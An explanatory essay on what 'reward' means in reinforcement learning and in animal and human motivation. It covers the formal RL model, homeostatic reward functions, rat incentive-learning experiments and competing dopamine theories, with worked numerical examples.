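# Reward in Reinforcement Learning and Human Motivation

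## Reinforcement learning, motivation and the meanings of "reward"

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning how to act from a numerical score, which researchers call reward. An agent, which may be a program, a robot or an animal, receives a reward after each attempt, and a higher number is better. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find out by trial which actions lead to high rewards, and some do so only much later.

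The idea came from animal psychology. Edward Thorndike, who watched cats learn to escape from boxes, stated the "law of effect" in 1911: a satisfying state of affairs after an action strengthens the tendency to repeat it. Psychologists call this strengthening reinforcement, but Barto (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that they do not use the phrase "reinforcement learning". Engineers and early artificial intelligence researchers adopted the phrase in the 1960s for a family of algorithms partly inspired by Thorndike's law.

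Collins (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes uses of the term "reinforcement learning" (RL) by field. Cognitive scientists use it for the behaviour of people and animals that learn which choices to make from reward and punishment, artificial intelligence researchers for a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them, and neuroscientists for a particular brain circuit. Collins also warns against treating these uses as interchangeable. People learn from rewards partly by holding a rule in working memory or recalling a single past event, neither of which is an RL algorithm. Someone who gets better at a task when paid for it has therefore learned from reward, but not necessarily through an RL algorithm.

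A programmer writes the reward for an artificial system, but the origin of reward in humans is an open question. Hunger, pleasure, curiosity and deliberately chosen goals are all candidates, though people may have nothing that plays quite the same role as reward in the algorithm. Judging the candidates requires understanding that role.

### The formal model

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, meaning everything about the situation that matters for the problem, and takes an action a. A transition function then determines the next state, often only with some probability. A reward function determines the reward:

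r = R(s, a)

The reward function is a rule that assigns a reward to every situation, including those the agent never meets. The reward signal is the single number the agent receives at a given moment. The agent always receives this signal, but in many problems it cannot observe the function that produces it.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each state. Policies often involve chance. Collins gives the example of a diner who goes to a favourite restaurant 90% of the time and somewhere else the other 10%. Trying other places means some worse dinners, but it is the only way to find a better restaurant. RL researchers call this exploration, and nearly all their algorithms need some of it.

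An RL algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect over the future, usually with a discount for delay. This total is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.81 if it is two steps away and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

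The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | starting in s]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes. Reward and value are easy to confuse because either could be called "rewarding" in ordinary speech. Backgammon, an example Barto uses, shows the difference. If a program receives a reward only for winning, an early move that prepares a much later advance earns zero reward. The position it leads to may still have a high value, because wins tend to follow from it. Programs of this kind choose their moves by value, and the values depend on the reward.

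The learner does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. The most influential method, temporal-difference learning, relies on a simple relation: the value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. After one step, then, the learner has its old estimate, V(s), and a slightly better informed one, r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state that came next. The gap between them is the reward prediction error:

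δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, again between 0 and 1, sets how far.

### A tone and a piece of cheese

Suppose a mouse hears a tone and then gets a piece of cheese. The cheese is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. The mouse has never heard the tone before, so V(tone) starts at 0. The trial ends with the cheese, so no more reward follows and V(s′) is 0.

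On the first trial the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Adding half of that to the estimate raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the second trial the cheese is half expected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Trial | Tone's value before | Reward | Prediction error | Tone's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The reward is the same on every trial, but the error shrinks. Because the error drives learning, the mouse learns nothing from a piece of cheese it fully expects. If the cheese fails to arrive on the fourth trial, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the tone's value drops to about 0.44, which is lower than it was after the first trial.

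On the first trial, the reward and the error are both 1, so a brain cell that fires when the mouse gets its cheese could be signalling either one. Only later trials can separate them. By the third trial, the reward is still 1, but the prior value is 0.75 and the error is 0.25. Much of the evidence on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, depends on this distinction between reward and error.

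### The psychologist's vocabulary

Psychologists had described the same events for decades, in terms that only partly match the mathematics. For a hungry mouse, the cheese is a primary reward, meaning that it is rewarding without prior learning. Barto links the term to behaviour that directly affects survival and reproduction, such as eating, drinking and escaping. The tone becomes a secondary reward, meaning that it has become rewarding by repeatedly coming before another reward.

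In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues match primary reward to the reward in the algorithm and secondary reward to the learned value function. To see why, suppose that after its third trial the mouse gets a lever that switches on the tone. When it first presses the lever, it moves from a state worth 0 to a state worth 0.875, so the error is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875. This large positive error strengthens lever-pressing before the cheese arrives. If the cheese then stops coming, the tone loses its value over further trials and with it the power to reinforce lever-pressing, a loss psychologists call extinction.

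Money is the standard example of a secondary reward in humans, and Collins lists it alongside tokens and points. Collins also allows for more abstract reinforcers, such as gaining information or reaching a goal that carries no external prize. Psychologists who study motivation have long disputed whether these abstract reinforcers become rewarding through earlier pairing with food and comfort or are rewarding from the start.

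Other terms concern why an animal acts at all, and why now. A drive is a motivating state that a bodily need produces; it grows with the distance from a desired internal state, as hunger grows with time since the last meal. An incentive is an outside object or situation that attracts behaviour. Drives push and incentives pull, but they interact, because cheese attracts a hungry mouse more than a full one. Barto describes an account from the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who treated the two as factors to multiply:

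motive state = internal state × incentive factor

Under this formula, a full mouse in front of cheese has no motive to eat, and neither does a starving mouse in front of a stone. The RL model can account for this by including the body's condition in the state. For example, R(hungry, eat cheese) might be 1 and R(full, eat cheese) might be 0.

Extrinsic motivation means doing something for a separate outcome, such as pay or a prize. Intrinsic motivation means doing it for its own sake or, in the words of Richard Ryan and Edward Deci that Barto quotes, "because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". Machine learning researchers use "intrinsic reward" more narrowly, for a number that a program computes from the agent's own learning or experience, such as a bonus for reaching a state it has never visited. Because the psychological term refers to a person's reasons rather than a formula, a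 novelty bonus that makes a robot explore is at best a model of curiosity. Singh and colleagues treat intrinsic rewards as primary, meaning that they are in place from the start of the agent's life. They reject the view that only extrinsic rewards are primary and that intrinsic ones are secondary, gaining their value by leading to primary rewards such as food.

### The cheese and the signal

In the worked example, "reward" meant the number 1, but in everyday speech it would mean the cheese. Barto thinks the difference is important enough that the field should correct its terminology, and he adopts the usage of the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. He quotes Schultz as saying that "Rewards are objects or events that make us come back for more", while reward signals are what reward neurons in the brain produce. What RL researchers call the reward is therefore better called the reward signal.

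An object's properties alone do not determine the reward signal. The same piece of cheese can produce a strong signal before lunch and a weak one after it. A signal can also arise with no object present, as in Barto's examples of recalling a memory and entertaining a thought. Under the definition in Scholarpedia's *Reward*, the motivating power of objects and activities likewise depends on processes inside the brain.

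Readers from computer science may misread the term "reward functions" in Schultz's *Reward* (2015). Schultz describes three, including learning, and uses the term for the jobs that rewards do for an animal, not for a mathematical rule from situations to numbers. In a separate review, Schultz (2015) argues that reward variables are theoretical constructs, but that the matching signals in neurons are physical and measurable, and that this confirms the constructs. That conclusion may be a little hasty, because a measurement shows only that a neuron fires. An experiment like the later cheese trials is needed to show which construct the firing corresponds to.

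### Where the critic sits

In textbook diagrams of RL, the agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back states and rewards. The part of the environment that computes the reward signal is called the critic.

If the mouse is literally the agent and the laboratory is its environment, something in the room would have to give the mouse a number, which is odd. Barto instead defines the RL agent as the component of the animal that handles learning from reward. Everything else, including the rest of the animal, is that component's environment. This environment has an external part, which is the world, and an internal part, which includes the body and most of the nervous system. Barto and Şimşek write in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, "The critic is in an animal's head." It therefore belongs to the internal part of the environment.

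In this picture, a round of learning begins when the mouse bites the cheese. Its senses pass the taste to the internal environment, which combines it with the mouse's current level of hunger. The critic turns the combination into a reward signal. The learning component uses this signal to correct its estimates, then issues a decision. Singh and colleagues prefer "decision" to "action" because muscles carry out the action, and muscles are also part of the environment. Some decisions are not visible from the outside; Barto mentions the release of a hormone.

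One might ask why the critic should not go inside the agent as well, now that both are inside the mouse. The usual convention is to end the agent where its power to change things at will ends. If the learning component could set its own reward, it could write down a 1 at every step, and no problem would remain for it to solve. So the critic sits inside the animal but outside the learner. (Many RL systems also contain an "adaptive critic", which estimates values. That one does belong to the learner, and only the name connects it with the critic that issues rewards.)

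Every reward signal therefore arises internally. Praise is a sound, and it rewards a child only through the way the child's nervous system processes it. The same is true of a salary. Barto and Şimşek accept that all reward is intrinsic in this model. This means that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation can't be distinguished by where the reward arises. They can't be distinguished by whether the trigger lies outside the body either, since curiosity is usually about something external and the appeal of food depends on the body's internal state.

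Barto and Şimşek suggest a different distinction. Extrinsic reward comes from a function that someone designed for one particular problem, such as playing backgammon, and intrinsic reward comes from a function that helps with learning across many problems. This distinction suits an engineer who has set the problem, but it is harder to apply to a mouse or a person, for whom nobody has set one. By 2012, Barto had given up on a sharp distinction and argued for a continuum.

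Barto's boundary is a proposal for how to apply the theory to animals, and does not by itself show that they contain a critic. It fits almost any creature whose nervous system evaluates things, so it is useful as a framework but weak as a prediction. Barto also notes that one organism might contain several RL agents, each with its own reward signal. If this is true of people, there is no single human reward to find.

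### Received reward and inferred reward

So far, reward has meant something that a learner receives. The critic produces a number, and how the learner's estimates change depends on that number. A claim about reward in this sense is therefore a claim about causes inside the animal.

Economists and computer scientists often start from an agent's behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it. The result is an inferred reward, and inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding one. Suppose an observer sees the trained mouse run to the food tray whenever the tone sounds, and writes down "1 for cheese, 0 for anything else". That function may predict the mouse's behaviour very well but still differ from what the critic computes, which could be 1 for the taste of fat. The two functions agree on every trial as long as cheese is the only fatty thing in the box.

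An observer could even fit a reward function to a clockwork mouse that always rolls towards the tray. The function would predict the mouse's movements, although the mouse receives no reward and learns nothing. Barto cites an argument by David McFarland and Thomas Bösser that motivational language is not useful for a clockwork automaton, because the automaton does not weigh alternatives.

Received and inferred reward both come from a rule that assigns numbers to situations and actions, but claims about them require different evidence. To support a claim about received reward, a researcher has to show that some signal in the nervous system shapes later learning. For inferred reward, the researcher only has to show that the function accounts for what the agent does, and perhaps for what it will do in new circumstances. The claim that people maximise reward could therefore be true of inferred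 reward and false of received reward, or the reverse.

### What the theory takes as given

RL theory does not settle what the human reward is in either sense. Barto writes that the standard theory takes the reward signal "as a given" and does not explain the processes that generate it. A well-posed problem needs a reward function, but this can be any bounded function from states, or from states and actions, to numbers. Barto concedes that this approach avoids much of what motivation means in an animal, and quotes the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's complaint that RL has a "tortuous relationship" with the study of conditioning. Barto still considers the approach a strength because the algorithms do not depend on where the reward comes from. Researchers could therefore develop them without first agreeing on a theory of motivation, and could apply them to very different problems.

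Reinforcement learning theory does not specify what counts as reward, and this is a real gap when studying people. In the cheese example, the value of 1 was stipulated, and the calculation would have been the same for a mouse that found cheese disgusting. Collins observes that research on human learning also usually takes the definition of reward for granted, and considers the nature of animals' reward function a fundamental question that the field often overlooks. The answer makes a large difference to behaviour. A mouse whose critic issues a 1 for cheese learns to press the lever, while the same algorithm in the same box teaches the mouse to leave the lever alone if the critic issues a 1 for every moment of quiet.

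## Bodily needs as a reward function

One way to fill that gap is to tie reward to the body. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that events reward an animal by relieving its bodily needs. As Barto summarises the theory, a drive such as hunger energises behaviour, and any behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely. Reducing a drive is therefore the primary reward, and all other rewards are secondary.

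Hull took the principle from physiology. The body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar roughly constant by correcting any departure from the normal range, a process the physiologist Walter Cannon called homeostasis.

Defining reward in bodily terms gives the theory an advantage over many other accounts of reward, because the definition can be tested and found wrong. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out a circularity in which theories of conditioning assume that animals seek reward, while behaviourists define reward as what animals seek. A researcher can measure blood sugar without watching what the animal chooses, so a bodily definition avoids this problem.

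### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin turned Hull's idea into a reward function that an RL algorithm can use. They describe the body as a list of regulated variables, such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal level called its setpoint. The drive D is the body's distance from its setpoints:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* is its setpoint. The exponents n and m set the shape of the function; if both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

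r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the only variable is an energy level with a setpoint of 100. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. An animal at level 80 has a drive of 20² = 400. Each meal adds 10 to its level.

| Meal | Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
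| 3 | 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The food is the same each time, but the third meal is a punishment because it takes the animal past its setpoint. The first meal is worth more than the second because the drive is based on the squared distance from the setpoint. If the drive were just the distance, both meals would be worth 10.

A larger meal is not always better either. From level 80, a meal that adds 20 is worth 400, but one that adds 40 is worth nothing, because it leaves the animal as far above the setpoint as it was below. In models that multiply deprivation by the size of the reward, as Bindra's formula does, a larger meal is always worth more to a deprived animal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest using this difference to test between the two kinds of model.

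The same curve makes the animal averse to risk. At level 80, a certain meal of 10 is worth 300, while a 50% chance of a meal of 20, and otherwise nothing, is worth only 200 on average. One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the animal is also 20 units short of water, the same meal of 10 is worth about 153 instead of 300. This fits findings cited by Keramati and Gutkin that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

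The brain has connections that could compute the body's distance from a setpoint. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. These effects are in the direction the theory requires, but they don't show that the brain computes this distance.

### Why seeking this reward stabilises the body

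Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can. Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂ and so on, until the body reaches its setpoint and the drive is 0. Each reward is the difference between two neighbouring values, so the discounted return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms gives

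G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀. If γ is below 1, it can raise its return only by lowering the sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted total of its future drive.

In the example, if γ is 0.9, an animal that eats two meals right away moves from 80 to 90 to 100 and earns 300 + 0.9 × 100 = 390. An animal that first starves down to 70 and then eats three meals gets rewards of −500, 500, 300 and 100, which total about 266 after discounting. Without discounting, both plans would earn 400 because eating would make up for the reward lost by starving, so the agent would have no reason to avoid starving itself first.

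Keramati and Gutkin conclude that bodily stability explains why animals discount future rewards at all. This seems stronger than their proof supports, because the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its current drive at every step would avoid the detour without discounting.

The proof also compares only paths that end at the setpoint, and it assumes that the animal's estimate of a food's effect on its body is right on average. It shows only that the definition is coherent, and experiments are needed to test whether animals compute anything like it.

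Evidence that animals prepare for needs before they arise supports the theory. Keramati and Gutkin describe a study in which rats received a distinctive cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory has trouble explaining this, because the response comes before any deficit and moves the body away from its setpoint. The homeostatic model can explain it, because a small deviation now is worth accepting if it prevents a larger one later.

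### Stored and recomputed values

The definition gives the reward of a meal once the animal eats it, but not the reward the animal expects beforehand if its needs have changed since it last ate. Suppose the mouse that learned to expect cheese after a tone is now full. A model-free learner, which stores values, still gives the tone a high value and lowers it only after the cheese proves less rewarding than expected. A model-based learner predicts that cheese will follow, works out how rewarding it would be to a full mouse, and lowers the tone's value at once.

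Barto describes an experiment, published by Mollenauer in 1971, that gives some evidence for recomputation. Rats learned to run along an alleyway for food, and hungry rats ran faster than sated ones. Rats trained hungry and then tested sated slowed down immediately, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding. But the evidence is fairly weak. Hull held that drive energises behaviour, so a sated rat might run slowly for lack of drive, without any new estimate of what the food is worth.

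In a 1992 experiment, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then gave some of them free access to food before a test in which the lever delivered nothing. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones, unless they had eaten the pellets while full before the training began, in which case they pressed less. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes the experiment's design.

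Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst, using 32 rats and two sweet or starchy drinks:

| State when first tasting the drink | State at test | Presses at test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Of the two groups tested while sated, only the one that had already tasted the drink in that state pressed less than the thirsty groups. If deprivation controlled pressing directly, as in Hull's theory, both should have pressed less. The differences among the other three groups were not statistically reliable, so the 107% is not evidence that sated rats press more. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) adds that when the lever delivered food again, Balleine's full rats stopped pressing after a few trials.

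These results support a learner that stores values, though the rats stored the value of the food, not of the lever press. The rats that cut back had never pressed the lever while full, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are worth little on a full stomach. In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Once sated, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had previously tasted while sated. So rats can recompute the value of an action, but in these experiments they did not work out the value of the food from their present need. The version of homeostatic RL that Keramati and Gutkin use for such tasks does compute the food's value from present need, and would have stopped pressing as soon as it was full.

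Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge's salt experiment is a striking case of recomputation. The essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes how a small stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to treat the stick as unpleasant, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with chemicals that cause severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. When the stick next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. A stored value could not have produced this, because everything the rats had learned about the stick was bad.

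The same essay suggests that distance to the outcome helps explain why these rats recomputed when Balleine's did not. The salt arrived within seconds of the cue, while a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the food tray and open its flap. Balleine's data fit this explanation. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap, so the response closest to the food changed at once with hunger. The smell of food at the flap may account for this instead, but the essay reports that a later study from the same group also found that experience played a larger role when the outcome was further off.

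The psychologist Anthony Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily, after eating watermelon one afternoon and being sick from too much wine that evening. The next morning he set off thirsty to find more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he got close to the stalls. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people, too, can seek out a food because of its old value, even when their body now reacts to it with nausea.

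### Mouth and gut

Digestion is slow, yet animals learn from food as soon as they taste it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates a food's effect on the body from its taste and smell, and computes the reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment by David McFarland in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. The animals learned to peck if the water went into the mouth, but not if it went through a tube into the stomach, even though both routes quenched thirst equally well. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate what it will do for the body.

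In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, Weber and Yee (2025) argue that the primary reward from food is interoceptive, meaning that it comes from sensing the body's internal condition. They argue that this signal arises during digestion, outside awareness, and keeps food rewarding. In their view, taste and smell are secondary or proxy rewards, which speed up learning but cannot sustain it.

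Recent work on mice supports part of this view. *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* describes a dopamine pathway that links flavours to the nutrients that follow them (The Transmitter, *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food*, 2026). Grove, Hakimi and colleagues in Zachary Knight's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, gave mice two flavoured drinks. Licking one triggered an infusion of glucose into the stomach, and licking the other an infusion of water. Over six days, the mice's preference for the glucose-paired flavour rose from 35% to 81%. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the midbrain during training, the preference rose only from 48% to 53%.

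The dopamine release began about 48 seconds after nutrients entered the stomach. It occurred mainly in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning associations, and not in the striatum, the usual focus of research on dopamine and reward. The release also depended on particular gut sensors. Glucose triggered it, but fructose, which also provides energy, did not. The brain therefore seems to respond to a few chemical signs of nutrition rather than to energy itself.

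It is less clear whether this signal counts as a "primary reward". Grove and colleagues created a preference for a calorie-free flavour by stimulating the pathway 20 seconds after the mice drank, so the signal can drive learning. But mice would not work for the stimulation alone, and earlier studies had found that animals learn to lick a flavoured drink, but not to press a lever, for nutrients delivered to the stomach. The reward in an RL algorithm can strengthen any action that precedes it, whereas this signal appears to support learning only about flavours.

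The evidence in humans is indirect. Grove and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of people who had drunk a milkshake and found dopamine release after the meal in the left amygdala, in the same part of the structure as in mice. Nobody has yet measured how dopamine in people responds to nutrients delivered straight to the stomach.

### Rewards without a need

Some eating is hard to explain by drive reduction. Barto lists observations that animals eagerly eat food that meets no bodily need, and that they have taste preferences from early infancy and even when they are not hungry. Calories do not explain food preferences either. *Rethinking Appetite* describes an experiment in which mice drank nearly twice as much of a mixture of fat and sugar as of either one alone, although the drinks had the same number of calories.

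To account for very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add to the reward a bonus T that does not depend on need. With a bonus of 150 in the earlier example, the third meal is worth 50 instead of −100, so the animal eats it and stops at 110. This reproduces overeating, but it means that something other than need contributes to the reward.

Electrical stimulation of the brain is another difficulty for drive reduction. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that animals would work for it, and animals do so even when they have no unmet bodily need. A defender of the theory could reply that the electrode produces the reward signal directly, bypassing the step where the brain takes account of need. The theory could then still explain where the signal normally comes from, but the reply also implies that an animal can learn from the signal, and work for it, without any need being reduced.

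Exploration is harder to reconcile with Keramati and Gutkin's theory, since hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. They accept that it covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and leave novelty and social rewards as open problems.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, are more hopeful about extending the account beyond bodily needs. They cite evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and thirst, also track an animal's need for company. They also mention a proposal that the financial goals people set themselves work as setpoints. Researchers can record from the circuit that tracks social need, but they have no such bodily measure of a financial setpoint. If the only evidence for that setpoint is what a person chooses, then reward once again means whatever the person seeks.

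## Dopamine, wanting and pleasure

A signal recorded in the brain could break this circularity. Dopamine is the best-studied candidate, and popular writers often call it the brain's reward chemical or pleasure chemical. In RL terms, however, a burst of dopamine could correspond to the reward, the value of a situation or the reward prediction error, and pleasure might correspond to any of these or none.

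### From the juice to the light

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, drew on years of recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come.

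Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. The RL quantities and the recordings then compare as follows.

| Event | Reward | Prediction error | Dopamine firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice fails to come | 0 | −1 | Dip |

The firing matches the error in every row, but the reward only in the first. It does not match value either, because value stays high for the whole wait between light and juice, while the burst is brief. The neurons are also sensitive to timing, and responded to expected juice again if it arrived half a second early or late.

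In the model that Schultz and colleagues propose, dopamine neurons receive reward as an input, combine it with the change in predicted value, and send out the prediction error. The reward signal must therefore come from somewhere else, and the recordings don't show what determines it. The neurons responded the same way to apple and juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

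Only 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved like this. Even so, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the resemblance to prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The resemblance is clearest in neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum.

Direct recordings of dopamine in people are rare because they require surgery. Kenneth Kishida and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in the striatum of 17 patients with Parkinson's disease, who played an investment game during an operation. The signal reflected both the reward prediction error on each patient's bet and how a different bet would have turned out, which the standard prediction error does not include. A good return on a small bet could lower dopamine, presumably because a larger bet would have earned more.

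### Stimulating and silencing the neurons

Recordings show that dopamine activity and prediction errors are correlated, but not that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a sound predicts sugar water, it learns little about a light that is added to the sound, because the sugar water arrives as expected and the prediction error is close to zero.

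The rats had 14 or 15 sessions in which a sound was paired with sugar, then four days in which the sound and a flashing light together were paired with sugar. Steinberg and colleagues had genetically altered some of the rats so that laser pulses would make their dopamine neurons fire. During the four days, one group of altered rats received a one-second train of pulses whenever it got sugar. A control group received the pulses between trials, and another received them with the sugar but lacked the genetic alteration. When the flashing light first appeared alone, the rats whose neurons had fired with the sugar spent more time at the sugar port than either control group (p = 0.025 or lower for both). The effect was short-lived, and over all three test trials it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

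Stimulation also slowed the loss of a learned habit. When the researchers replaced the sugar with water or gave nothing, rats that received stimulation at the expected time kept going to the port more often than the controls did. Some of this difference remained the next day, without stimulation.

To check whether the stimulation worked simply by making the sugar more rewarding, Steinberg and colleagues paired the stimulation with one of two equally preferred flavours of sugar water. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which counts against the idea that dopamine added to the reward. The result is also a slight problem for the prediction-error account, because an artificial error might be expected to raise the value of the flavour paired with it.

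Other experiments support a role for dopamine in reinforcement. Natural rewards that are better than expected raise dopamine firing for only about 200 milliseconds. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) found that mimicking these short bursts was enough to make mice repeat an action. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reviews studies showing the opposite effect, in which rodents learned to avoid whatever led to the inhibition of their dopamine neurons.

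It is less clear what animals learn from these bursts. In model-free RL, an error adds value to whatever came before it. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) report three experiments in which they stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. The rats associated the earlier cues with the particular event that came next, even if that event was worthless to them, but the cues gained no value of their own.

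Rewards can also affect choice without this dopamine signal. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* describes a two-step decision task in which stimulating mice's dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome did not change their next choice. The data were about 21 times more likely if stimulation had no effect on choice than if it acted like a reward. The stimulation did make the mice start the next trial sooner. The mice probably used each reward as evidence about which option was currently more likely to lead to reward, and chose accordingly.

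### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error account even for the nucleus accumbens, where its support is strongest. In their model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back in memory for events that have preceded such rewards more often than chance would predict, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

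Looking back gives the probability that a cue came before a reward. To predict the future, the animal needs the probability that a reward will follow the cue. The model converts one into the other with Bayes' rule, which *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* sets out:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears ten tones, each followed by a drop of sugar, and gets ten more drops without a tone. The forward probability is 1, because sugar follows every tone. But a tone comes before only half of the 20 drops, so the backward probability is 0.5. Since rewards are twice as common as tones, multiplying the backward probability by 2 gives the forward probability.

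Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice for which the two accounts make different predictions. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response should be highest at the start and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but it rose in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to need time to learn that sugar was good.

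Another test used two cues in a row, followed by sugar. In temporal-difference learning, value passes back from the sugar to the second cue and from there to the first. Jeong and colleagues inhibited dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar came. In their simulations of the prediction-error model, this inhibition prevented learning. Every mouse still learned the task, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine release.

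They also added unannounced drops of sugar between trials, as in the example of the ten tones. The dopamine response to the cue fell quickly, although the cue still predicted sugar perfectly. Prediction-error theorists answer that if the wait between trials has value, unannounced sugar raises that value, so the cue is less of an improvement. If the cue is worth 0.9 and the wait is worth 0.1, the error at the cue is about 0.8. If the value of the wait rises to 0.4, the error drops to 0.5.

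In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this answer by giving mice extra rewards, which a separate cue announced for some of the mice. Unannounced extra rewards reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, but announced ones changed neither. This conflicts with ANCCR, because both kinds of extra reward lower the share of rewards that the original cue precedes. A temporal-difference model can explain the difference if it represents the time between trials suitably.

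Supporters of ANCCR reply in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have treated the two cues as similar because both led to the same reward. Announced extra rewards would then still count as following "the cue". Each side can explain the result by adding an assumption, either about how mice divide up time or about which cues they group together. It would help to measure both separately from dopamine. Jeong and colleagues had already conceded that they could not rule out every temporal-difference model, because theorists are free to choose a model's states.

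A newer finding seems harder for the standard model to explain. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards, so if the gap is ten times longer, they learn ten times as much per reward. ANCCR predicts this because it has to calculate all the terms in Bayes' rule over the same period. A temporal-difference model could match the result if its learning rate α grew with the gap, but the basic theory doesn't require this.

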